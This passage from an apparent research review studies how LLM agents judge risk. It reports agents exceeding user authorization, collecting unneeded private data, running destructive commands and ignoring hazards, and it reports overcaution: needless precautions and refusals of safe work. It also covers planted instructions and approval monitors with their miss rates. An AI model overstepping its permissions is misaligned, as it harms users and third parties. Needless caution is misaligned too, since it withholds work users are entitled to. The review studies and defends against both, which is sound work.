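In 91 pairs of tasks, the researchers changed whether the overstep would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. If agents were weighing the risk, the prospect of harm should have made them more careful. They overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would do harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception, overstepping in 17.9% of runs when it would do harm and 24.4% when it wouldn't. The other models may not have noticed the harm, or they may not have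 been basing their decisions on risk.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the level of effort and the type of work. This doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, because an agent that notices a doubtful case is more likely both to ask and to hold back. The simulated user also answered at once and always refused a proposal to overstep, which real users may not do. Even if asking accounted for the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

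*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in a test of 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that the user had not allowed. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email could use the contact record it was given, or also search a manager's mailbox for more background. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models exceeded their authorization in 43–61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data.

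On 86% of the tasks Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run finished without overstepping, so the permitted route was usually available. But they had automatically kept a task only if test agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. They therefore call the set of tasks a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Weaker models overstepped less, partly because they got less done. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks.

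An agent might collect unneeded data without misjudging anything. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *OVERACT* that agents treat leaving something out as worse than doing too much. As with the decision whether to attempt a task, the threshold for acting depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. If leaving out a needed record is four times as bad as fetching an unneeded one, an agent should fetch any record that the user has more than a 20% chance of needing. An agent that correctly estimates a 25% chance will fetch the record, which will be unneeded three times out of four. Because the estimate is already correct, changing this behaviour would require making the agent treat unneeded access as a more serious error.

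In the experiment, seven models with access to private data, such as bank and medical records, made about 0.7 unneeded requests per task on average. They made almost none when the user's wording was precise, but when it was vague, they made about 2.7 times as many requests as the task needed. That fits the explanation, because vague wording makes more records seem possibly useful. It would also fit agents underestimating the privacy risk, and the experiment didn't collect the models' estimates of usefulness or risk.

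### Needless precautions

An agent that wrongly treats safe actions as dangerous wastes the user's time, and researchers have found this error as easily as the opposite error of treating dangerous actions as safe. Luo and colleagues studied 18,922 real sessions in which developers used coding agents, and found 5,574 stretches where an agent took a precaution that the available facts made unnecessary. From these they built ParanoiaEval's 200 pairs of programming tasks. Only one task in each pair contains the fact that makes a precaution unnecessary.

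Across eight models and 9,600 runs, agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and 24.2% with it. They clearly responded to the fact, but often not enough. With the fact present, the rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 4.6 did best mainly because it seldom took precautions in either version. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded most to the fact, taking the precaution in 51.3% of runs without it and 17.7% with it.

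The kind of fact made a large difference.

| What the fact establishes | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen, for example because the program can regenerate lost data | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else handles the risk, such as an automatic test system | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has limited the amount of checking | 78.5% | 26.4% |
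| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Agents usually obeyed a limit or decision the user stated, but they responded much less to facts that made the danger impossible. They took almost as many precautions when something else already handled the risk as when nothing did.

Not all of these precautions show that the agent overestimated the risk. A backup usually takes much less time than recovering from a loss. An agent that reads a note saying the data can be regenerated could therefore reasonably make a backup even if it sees only a 1% chance that the note is out of date. Agents may also run extra tests out of habit, without estimating any risk.

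The precautions did make the agent's work worse for users, though. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 runs in which the agent had completed the task, without knowing which ones contained needless precautions. They gave the runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the rest, and would have accepted 38% of them unchanged, compared with 78% of the rest. Ordinary tests of the finished program would have missed most of these cases, because 93% of the runs with needless precautions still passed.

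The same model can overstep on some tasks and be too cautious on others. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the user's permission in about 15% of its AuthorizationBench runs and took needless precautions in 21% of its ParanoiaEval runs. These percentages can't show which error is more common in real work, because researchers chose the AuthorizationBench tasks to bring out overstepping and the ParanoiaEval tasks to bring out excessive caution.

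### How far the evidence supports systematic underestimation

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating how dangerous an action is from how the task looks. They took 157 records of agents at work, stopped each at a point where the next action could do harm, and had 20 models write the next thought and action. They then changed one thing that affects the danger, such as how many people the action touches or whether anyone can undo it, and kept the rest of the task as similar as possible. A panel of models judged separately whether the thought recognised the risk or treated the request as routine, and whether the action was safe.

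Models that recognised the risk were more likely to act safely, but some acted unsafely anyway. When the researchers removed the step where someone could review the action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Apparently the models often failed to take more care when nobody else would catch a mistake. The figure probably overstates this failure somewhat, because it covers only cases that were safe the first time, and a model whose choices vary would have acted unsafely in some of them on a second attempt even with the review step in place.

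Shang and colleagues varied the danger, but testing whether agents underestimate the risk of routine-looking actions requires varying how routine an action looks while keeping the danger the same. Their models also wrote a thought alongside the action but gave no probability of harm beforehand, so a model could have taken an unsafe action because it thought the risk was low or because it thought a higher risk was acceptable.

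SEAM does keep the danger fixed. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, so the booking no longer looked routine, but the pages and the consequences stayed the same. Harmful bookings fell by 16 to 81 percentage points in the general-purpose models. This is the strongest evidence that appearance matters. But the added sentence also combined the two facts for the agent and kept them in view until the end of the run. The agents might have done just as well with a neutral note stating the same two facts.

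AuthorizationBench has weaker evidence of the same kind. In 87 pairs of tasks, the pressure to overstep came either from a malicious instruction planted in the agent's surroundings or from something ordinary in the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs under the malicious pressure and 23.5% under the ordinary kind. Agents may be more careful when something looks suspicious, but the ordinary pressures may also have been more persuasive, or developers may have trained the models specifically to resist planted instructions.

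In simulated tasks, it is also unclear whether the agent believes the danger is real. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), agents controlled simulated household robots around hazards to people and animals. They often called a baby a doll and carried on with the task. Adding a sentence that said everything in the images was real lowered the rate of harm to 30.4%, from 37.4% with a neutral sentence. An agent that mistakes a baby for a doll has misjudged the risk, but it might not make that mistake in a real house. Most of the harm remained despite the reminder, so disbelief can't fully explain it.

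This evidence does not establish that agents generally underestimate the risk of routine-looking actions. In Akimitsu's experiment, an irrelevant passage made problems harder without raising the models' difficulty ratings, but the experiment concerned wrong answers, not harm. The agents in SEAM misjudged many harmful bookings at the last page, but they could recognise nearly all of them when given the facts and time to reason.

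A different explanation fits both SEAM and ParanoiaEval. Agents may give too little weight to facts they find while working, whether alarming or reassuring, and do what they normally do. If so, an agent that normally completes bookings would miss a danger mentioned in an email, and one that normally makes backups would make one even when a project file shows that it is pointless. In both tests, agents responded much more to what the user told them. In ParanoiaEval, the facts in the first two rows of the table were mostly in the project's files, and those in the last two were in the user's instruction.

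If agents underestimate risk whenever a task looks routine, most of their errors on ordinary work should come from too little care. If they instead neglect the facts they find, the errors should come from both too little and too much care, depending on each agent's habits. The results so far look more like the second pattern, although the tests used different models and the facts in ParanoiaEval differed in content as well as location.

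The answer also depends on the agent. The open-weight and flagship models in SEAM went ahead too readily, and more suspicion of ordinary bookings would probably have prevented harm. Claude Opus 5 almost never made a harmful booking, but it stopped on between a quarter and a third of the safe ones, and it took more needless precautions than any other model in ParanoiaEval. Making it more suspicious of routine work would mostly lead it to leave more work undone.

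## Ways to correct an agent's estimate of success

Most of the agents that forecast their own success were far too confident, so any method that lowers their estimates will improve their average calibration. But lowering every estimate by the same amount doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check, and it makes an agent more underconfident about work that really is easy. A better correction would lower confidence mainly on the tasks the agent will fail, including those that look easy.

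### Techniques tested on people

Asking people why they might be wrong can make them less sure of themselves. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting participants to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Neither experiment was about people's confidence in their own answers, though.

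Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had already tried a similar technique on quiz questions. They suspected that people look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest, so they had participants list reasons for and against each answer. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, report that participants got 69.7% of the questions right when they considered the alternative and 62.9% when they didn't. Some of the improvement in calibration therefore came from people switching to the right answer.

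Listing possible reasons for failure doesn't always improve calibration. It didn't in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), where some of the lawyers predicting case outcomes listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals.

Walters and colleagues suggest that people are overconfident partly because they forget what they don't know. To test this, they gave 254 participants eight questions with four possible answers each. Before stating their confidence, some participants wrote down two missing pieces of information that would help them choose, such as whether a certain car is a saloon. Others wrote down two reasons in favour of an answer they had rejected.

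| Prompt | Mean confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

Listing missing information lowered people's overconfidence by 8 points. About half of this drop came from lower confidence and the rest from more right answers, although the gain in right answers was small enough to be due to chance. Listing reasons for a rejected answer didn't lower confidence, and reduced overconfidence only because people got more answers right.

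These questions were hard, so a prompt that simply made everyone less confident would have looked successful. For their next experiment, Walters and colleagues therefore drew questions at random from nine subjects. The 250 participants answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one. Listing missing information lowered mean confidence from 67.8% to 62.8%, and overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Since the prompt always came second, practice or tiredness could explain part of the change. But participants who listed reasons in favor of an answer they had rejected worked in the same order, and their confidence fell by only 2 points.

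In the four subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, prompting them to list missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the other five, underconfidence grew only from 2.6 points to 3.9, which could easily be chance. This is encouraging for tasks that look easy, because people are overconfident in subjects whose questions look easier to them than they are. However, the evidence that the prompt worked better in the first four subjects is only suggestive (p = 0.063).

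The prompt can only bring out gaps that a person recognises when asked. An agent about to delete a volume might write that it doesn't know whether the production system uses the same volume, and then check. It won't write this if it doesn't know that two systems can share a volume.

People can also set aside the details of a case and ask how often similar cases have succeeded. Some indirect evidence that this helps comes from people who regularly learn how their judgments turned out. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, cites studies in which weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players showed little or no overconfidence. However, these people are also experts who make the same kind of judgment repeatedly. But Moore and Healy's participants saw their results after every quiz and still didn't get steadily better at estimating their own scores.

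A developer can automatically record how often an agent succeeds at similar tasks. If the agent has completed 30 of 40 database migrations, 75% is a reasonable forecast for the next one, give or take about 13 points. The hard part is deciding which tasks are similar. Grouping together all the tasks that looked easy would turn the face-value agent from the earlier example into the calibrated one, but it still couldn't tell which of those tasks are hard.

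### Separating the estimate from the answer

Researchers usually ask a model for its confidence together with its answer. Xu and colleagues thought that producing the answer might interfere with judging it. They showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, when the models gave their answer and confidence together and when they gave them separately. The models got roughly 90% of the school and college biology questions right.

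| Model | School and college biology | Expert science | All nine question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 → 13.7 | 42.5 → 16.8 | 27.0 → 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.3 → 14.2 | 49.1 → 16.1 | 33.2 → 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 → 4.9 | 37.3 → 15.7 | 23.2 → 13.2 |

(Xu and colleagues give GPT-4o's overall reduction as 58.4%, but their scores for the nine sets show that this figure is Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

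The overall averages don't show how much the method worsened calibration on easy questions. Llama's calibration error on college biology rose from 1.4 points to 17.1, although it got 90% of the questions right both times. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points, so at least 7 points of that error must be underconfidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

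Asking for the total number of correct answers may lower confidence even without the separation. In a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students were overconfident about single answers but underestimated their totals. Xu and colleagues checked this by having models answer ten questions and then say how many they got right. GPT-4o's average error was 17.9 points, about halfway between its errors with the other two methods, so the switch to totals may explain about half of its improvement. Claude's error was 38.7 points, worse than with the usual method, so its improvement must come from the separation.

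The method can also lower confidence too far on hard questions. With the usual method, GPT-4o got 31% of 100 short factual questions right, with a mean confidence of 87%. With the new method, it got 36% right with a mean confidence of 25%, so it went from 56 points overconfident to 11 points underconfident. Xu and colleagues report a calibration error of 6 points for the new method on these questions, but that must be wrong, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and the success rate.

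These results come from 2024 models answering quiz questions. For agents, having a separate forecaster does not seem to be enough. Kaddour and colleagues asked an agent that wasn't going to do the task to forecast success before the work began, and the forecasts were 35 to 77 points too high.

### Telling the agent to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch didn't handle, before it gave an estimate. In the standard version, the agent read the finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct without this instruction.

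One patch, which failed, was meant to make a library website return a new identifier for each book. The standard reviewer saw a small, sensible addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that another function would still leave out the identifier, and gave it a 25% chance.

The table shows each model's results, with the standard review first. The last two rows show how much the bug-hunting instruction lowered the mean estimate.

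| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall on patches that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall on patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

Calibration error fell for all three models. But since most of the patches failed, it would have fallen even if the instruction had only made the reviewers lower their estimates for every patch. To test whether the reviewers had become better at telling working patches from failing ones, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the estimates fell for each group.

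GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount, about 12 points, on patches that passed and patches that failed, so the instruction didn't help to identify the bad ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the patches that failed, which suggests that the search found real faults. But with only 100 tasks, differences of this size could be chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

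The instruction also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52. Taking the lower of the forecasts GPT made before and after the work reduced its calibration error almost as much, to 0.32. Even after looking for bugs, all three reviewers had worse Brier scores than they would have got by always stating the model's average success rate (0.31 versus 0.23 for GPT, 0.51 versus 0.17 for Gemini, and 0.26 versus 0.20 for Claude).

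Failed patches that look right are the closest thing in this experiment to tasks that look easy. In the standard review, the agents gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. The bug hunt reduced this share to 45%, which is still almost half. Any method that lowered all the estimates would have produced some of that reduction.

### Rescaling estimates with past results

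If an agent's estimates are simply too high, a developer can correct them without another prompt. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, learns a correction from past runs with known outcomes. It first converts each stated confidence c to log-odds:

log-odds = log(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Because they have no upper or lower limit, the developer can stretch and shift them without ever producing a probability above 100% or below zero:

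new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−new log-odds))

A program then finds the values of a and b that make the known outcomes most probable. Changing b raises or lowers all the estimates, and changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together.

One agent in an earlier example estimated a 90% chance of success on each of five tasks and succeeded at four, then estimated 70% on each of five others and succeeded at two. Platt scaling fits these runs best with a = 1.33 and b = −1.53, which turns 90% into 80% and 70% into 40%. This leaves no calibration error on these runs, whereas subtracting 20 points from each estimate left an error of 0.10. If the agent estimates 80% on its next task, the corrected estimate is 58%.

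Platt scaling, like subtracting 20 points from every estimate, leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as the slope a is positive. If confidence has no relation to success, the best value of a is about zero, and every task gets the average success rate as its estimate.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the estimates from GPT's standard reviews, which reduced calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. This supports their conclusion that the bug hunt improved GPT's estimates only in ways that rescaling could, since the estimates only needed to be lower.

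The error of 0.01 is probably too low. In the ten-task example, the error is zero because it is measured on the same tasks that determined a and b. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they scored the rescaled estimates on tasks left out of the fitting. If they had fitted the correction to 50 tasks and scored it on the other 50, chance differences between the two halves would typically have produced an error of at least 0.08. An error of 0.08 would still be much lower than 0.30.

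Platt scaling can correct overconfidence on tasks that look easy, because it adjusts estimates based on the agent's own confidence. But like the record of similar cases, it doesn't show which of those tasks are actually hard.

The correction also works poorly on tasks with a different success rate. Suppose a developer fits it on a benchmark where an agent states 73% and succeeds 35% of the time. If a is 1, b must be about −1.6. The developer then applies it to routine chores, where the agent states 90% and succeeds 95% of the time. The corrected confidence is 64%, so the agent goes from 5 points underconfident to 31. The developer could fit a separate correction for routine chores, but collecting enough failures would take many runs.

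### Using the record of the whole run

Platt scaling can't tell apart two tasks on which the agent stated the same confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, address this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which estimates the chance of success from the record of a whole run. The formula has the same form as Platt scaling but uses 48 inputs instead of one:

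new log-odds = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b

Of the 48 inputs, 43 come from the probabilities that the model computes for each token it writes. Nineteen of these describe how the probabilities change from step to step, 14 describe them in the first and last steps, and 10 describe how much they vary within a step. The other five inputs describe the length of the run, such as the number of steps and the tokens per step. A reduced version of the method drops inputs that add little, keeping an average of about 5 to 23, depending on the benchmark.

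Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks with up to 500 runs each, mainly using GPT-4.1. They scored each run with weights fitted to other runs. The table shows the calibration error for three of the benchmarks, with the AUROC in brackets. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has questions that are hard even for experts.

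| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.121 (0.655) | 0.454 (0.593) | 0.656 (0.614) |
| Token probabilities in last step, rescaled | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduced | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

The large fall in calibration error on HLE overstates the method's advantage over simple rescaling. The second row uses temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number and has no b. It can lower an estimate of 90% towards 50% but never below. Judging by the published scores, the agent got only about 10% of the HLE questions right, so temperature scaling could not have reduced the error much below 0.4. Platt scaling can lower estimates as far as necessary, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it. Their own method's Brier score on HLE was 0.090,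 about what an agent would get by stating 10% for every question.

The AUROC is better evidence that the extra inputs help, because rescaling can't improve it. Holistic Trajectory Calibration had a higher AUROC than all the simpler methods, by about 0.05 on SimpleQA and GPQA and 0.02 on HLE.

When Zhang and colleagues pooled the runs from seven benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.843 with all 48 inputs and 0.783 with only the five that describe length. Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. A formula can score well on a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks just by distinguishing the benchmarks, and the reduced version did not reach 0.843 on any single benchmark.

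The researchers also fitted the formula to one benchmark and applied it to another. Weights fitted to SimpleQA had an error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, slightly lower than the 0.082 for weights fitted to HotpotQA itself. But weights fitted to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, had an error of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 for weights fitted to HLE.

The AUROC on HLE was almost the same with either set of weights (0.645 and 0.644), so the formula from MMLU-Pro ranked the runs just as well. But its estimates were far too high, presumably because the agent succeeds much more often on MMLU-Pro. A developer who applies such a formula to a new kind of work could therefore keep the weights and refit only b, which requires far fewer results.

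Fitting the formula to many kinds of task also helps with calibration. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that often require planning and several tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a formula fitted to GAIA itself, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

None of these results show how well the method works on tasks that look easy, and there is reason to expect it to do poorly on them. An agent that wrongly believes it is working on a test copy may write a destructive command in a short run with high token probabilities throughout. The formula could hardly distinguish this run from one in which the agent really was working on a test copy.

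### Training with a scoring rule

The methods so far leave the model itself unchanged. Hathidara instead trained a small agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to state better probabilities by rewarding it according to how each run ended. The reward for each stated confidence is one minus its Brier score. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, an agent that states c when its true chance of success is p earns on average

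1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent can change only the last term, so its average reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its chance of success, p. If that chance is 60%, its average reward is 0.76 for stating 60%, 0.72 for stating 80% and 0.60 for stating 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rewards don't encourage an agent to state its true chance of success. Suppose the reward is one minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent with a 60% chance of success would receive 0.52 on average by stating 60% and 0.60 by stating 100%. This reward would train the agent to claim certainty whenever success was more likely than failure.

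Rewarding good forecasts could also tempt an agent to fail on purpose. An honest agent that is certain to fail earns the full reward of 1 for its forecast, while one with an even chance earns 0.75. Hathidara therefore also rewards success. With equal weights, the total expected reward for an honest agent is

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

This always rises with p, so the agent gains nothing by making itself fail.

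During training, the agent attempted each household task six times and stated its confidence at every step. The training program then made outputs more likely if their reward was above the average for that task. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards, and a control version rewarded for success and for stating confidence in the right format, whatever the number. The table shows results on 128 new tasks.

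| | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Mean confidence, all steps | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8.2–16.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

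Much of the fall in calibration error comes from learning that agents usually fail at these tasks, since always stating the average success rate of 5.7% per step would also bring the error close to zero.

Two of the trained versions had errors of about 0.11 and the other two about 0.05 because their rewards included different bonuses. The first pair earned a small bonus for stating a confidence, c, near 50%, worth 0.4 × c(1 − c). This bonus moves the confidence that earns the most reward from the true chance of success, p, to (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent that is certain to fail earns the most by stating 14%. The second pair instead earned a bonus for departing from the average confidence for the task, and their mean confidence was only about 8%.

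The AUROC figures show that the agents learned more than the average success rate. The improvement was present at the first step, before the agents had seen the result of any action. It came from recognising which tasks would fail, since the agents did not clearly improve at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

The untrained agent could already rank the tasks fairly well after a few steps. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks in which it was most confident over the first three steps, 36% of its runs would have succeeded, and after training the figure was 35–36%. Training mainly helps the agent judge the task earlier, which matters most when the first action could be costly or harmful.

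Training helped less on the steps where the agent was most confident. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share belonging to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But across all steps, the agent was still overconfident where its confidence was highest, and within the top tenth, higher confidence didn't reliably mean a higher chance of success. Hathidara advises against relying on the very highest values alone. A user who skipped checks only when the agent was most confident would be doing this.

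Hathidara repeated the training in a text adventure game, where the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones, gaining 0.07 in AUROC over the first three steps. Comparison with a control version didn't establish that the confidence reward caused the gain. On the household tasks, a model twice the size gained 0.03 in AUROC, which could be chance.

Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so the test tasks were new but of a familiar kind. An agent that has learned to estimate its chance of success at about 10% because it usually fails at household tasks might give the same estimate for a chore it almost always completes.

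## Ways to catch actions whose risk was misjudged

Better forecasts of success are not enough to prevent harm. To judge the risk of a command, an agent has to know what the command will do, and the command's text may not show it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, which follows the clean-up instructions in a project file called the Makefile and then rebuilds the program. In one project, the clean-up instructions delete only temporary files, which the rebuild recreates, but in another, the same command deletes the source code and the project's history.

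Developers have four main ways to catch such an action or limit the damage.

| Method | Main cost | Does the agent have to notice the danger? | What it can't stop or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run in a copy | Seconds per command, and a copy to run it in | No, if someone or something else checks the effects | Effects that leave the copy during the trial |
| Asking the user | The user's time and attention | Only if the agent chooses when to ask | Anything the user approves by mistake |
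| Fixed rules for irreversible actions | Interruptions and blocked harmless work | No | Harm from actions the rules don't cover |
| Backups | Storage, and time spent restoring | No, but someone has to notice the damage later | A message already sent or a secret already read |

### Trial runs

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Caper can restore to an earlier state. Each time the agent proposes a command, Caper goes through four steps:

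1. It saves a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there and records what happens, without showing the agent the output.
2. It condenses the record into a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the network and reads of passwords.
3. A separate language model, the approver, compares these effects with the user's request and the conversation so far.
4. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

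In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two benchmarks. The first was *SABER* by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in which agents receive reasonable requests in software projects where a careless approach does harm. Tasks ended in harm 6.7% of the time with Caper, 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems, and 19.7% when the same agent ran with no approval step.

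The 6.7% doesn't show how well Caper catches misjudged routine actions, because Wu and colleagues don't report harm separately for the three kinds of task in this comparison. Of the 682 SABER tasks, 275 involve malicious instructions planted in the project, and resisting those is a different problem from judging routine work correctly. Another 174 have no attacker, but the agent may choose a needlessly risky method. In the remaining 233, something in the project shows that the request is dangerous.

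Hu and colleagues do report the groups separately in their own tests of 13 older models. Excluding runs where the model failed to do the work or refused needlessly, the models did harm in 70% of runs with planted instructions, 68% with no attacker and 83% with warning signs in the project. The last figure fits the earlier suggestion that agents give too little weight to facts they find while working.

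Caper prevented harm on SABER, but it rarely turned a harmful run into a useful one. The share of runs with a safe outcome, meaning either a finished task or a justified refusal, was 66.6% without approval and 67.8% with Caper. The share that ended in neither harm nor a safe outcome rose from 13.7% to 25.5%.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also damages an unrelated file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked the command in one of the 102 safe versions.

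Five of the other systems judge only text, and each blocked the harmful command about as often as its harmless counterpart. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was therefore about zero. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, and its d′ was about 3.3. The benchmark favours Caper because the text is deliberately uninformative. It shows the value of observing effects, but not how much harm Caper would prevent in ordinary work.

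Wu and colleagues also varied what the approver could see.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Having the approver predict a command's effects reduced harm at least as much as letting it observe them, but it still blocked most of the harmless commands. Thinking harder about a command can make an approver more cautious, but here the approver had to see the effects to tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

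It also matters who looks at the effects. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent undo it. In Wu and colleagues' test, agents undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 where they undid nothing, 33 did. This protection depends on the agent noticing the danger. (YoloFS also holds all changes until the user approves them. Wu and colleagues scored the tasks before that review, so the 35.3% harm rate they give for YoloFS is too high for a user who reviews carefully.)

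In Zhong and colleagues' own test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. For example, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source code folder, but mistook this for a normal part of deployment.

Caper's approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the sandbox added about half a second when the command was allowed. A SABER task involves about ten commands, so the total delay was roughly 40 seconds per task. Model charges rose from $0.006 to $0.019 per task.

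Caper can reverse only what happens inside the sandbox, so it cuts off the network and reports any attempt to connect. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's volume by sending a request to Railway. Caper would have blocked and reported that request, but the trial couldn't have shown that the volume held the production database. A trial run of booking a hot tub for a pregnant client would also show nothing unexpected, because the booking itself is the harm.

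### Approval by users and by a second model

Coding agents have traditionally asked the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Even careful users can have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of proposed actions if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The observers in Wolfe's baggage experiment similarly missed more tools when tools were rare.

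The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Real users seem to review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Permission prompts show the command rather than its effects, so even a careful user who saw `make clean && make` would have to read the Makefile to know what it deletes.

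Asking also takes up the user's time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and removes tool output because it might contain planted instructions. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones.

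When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

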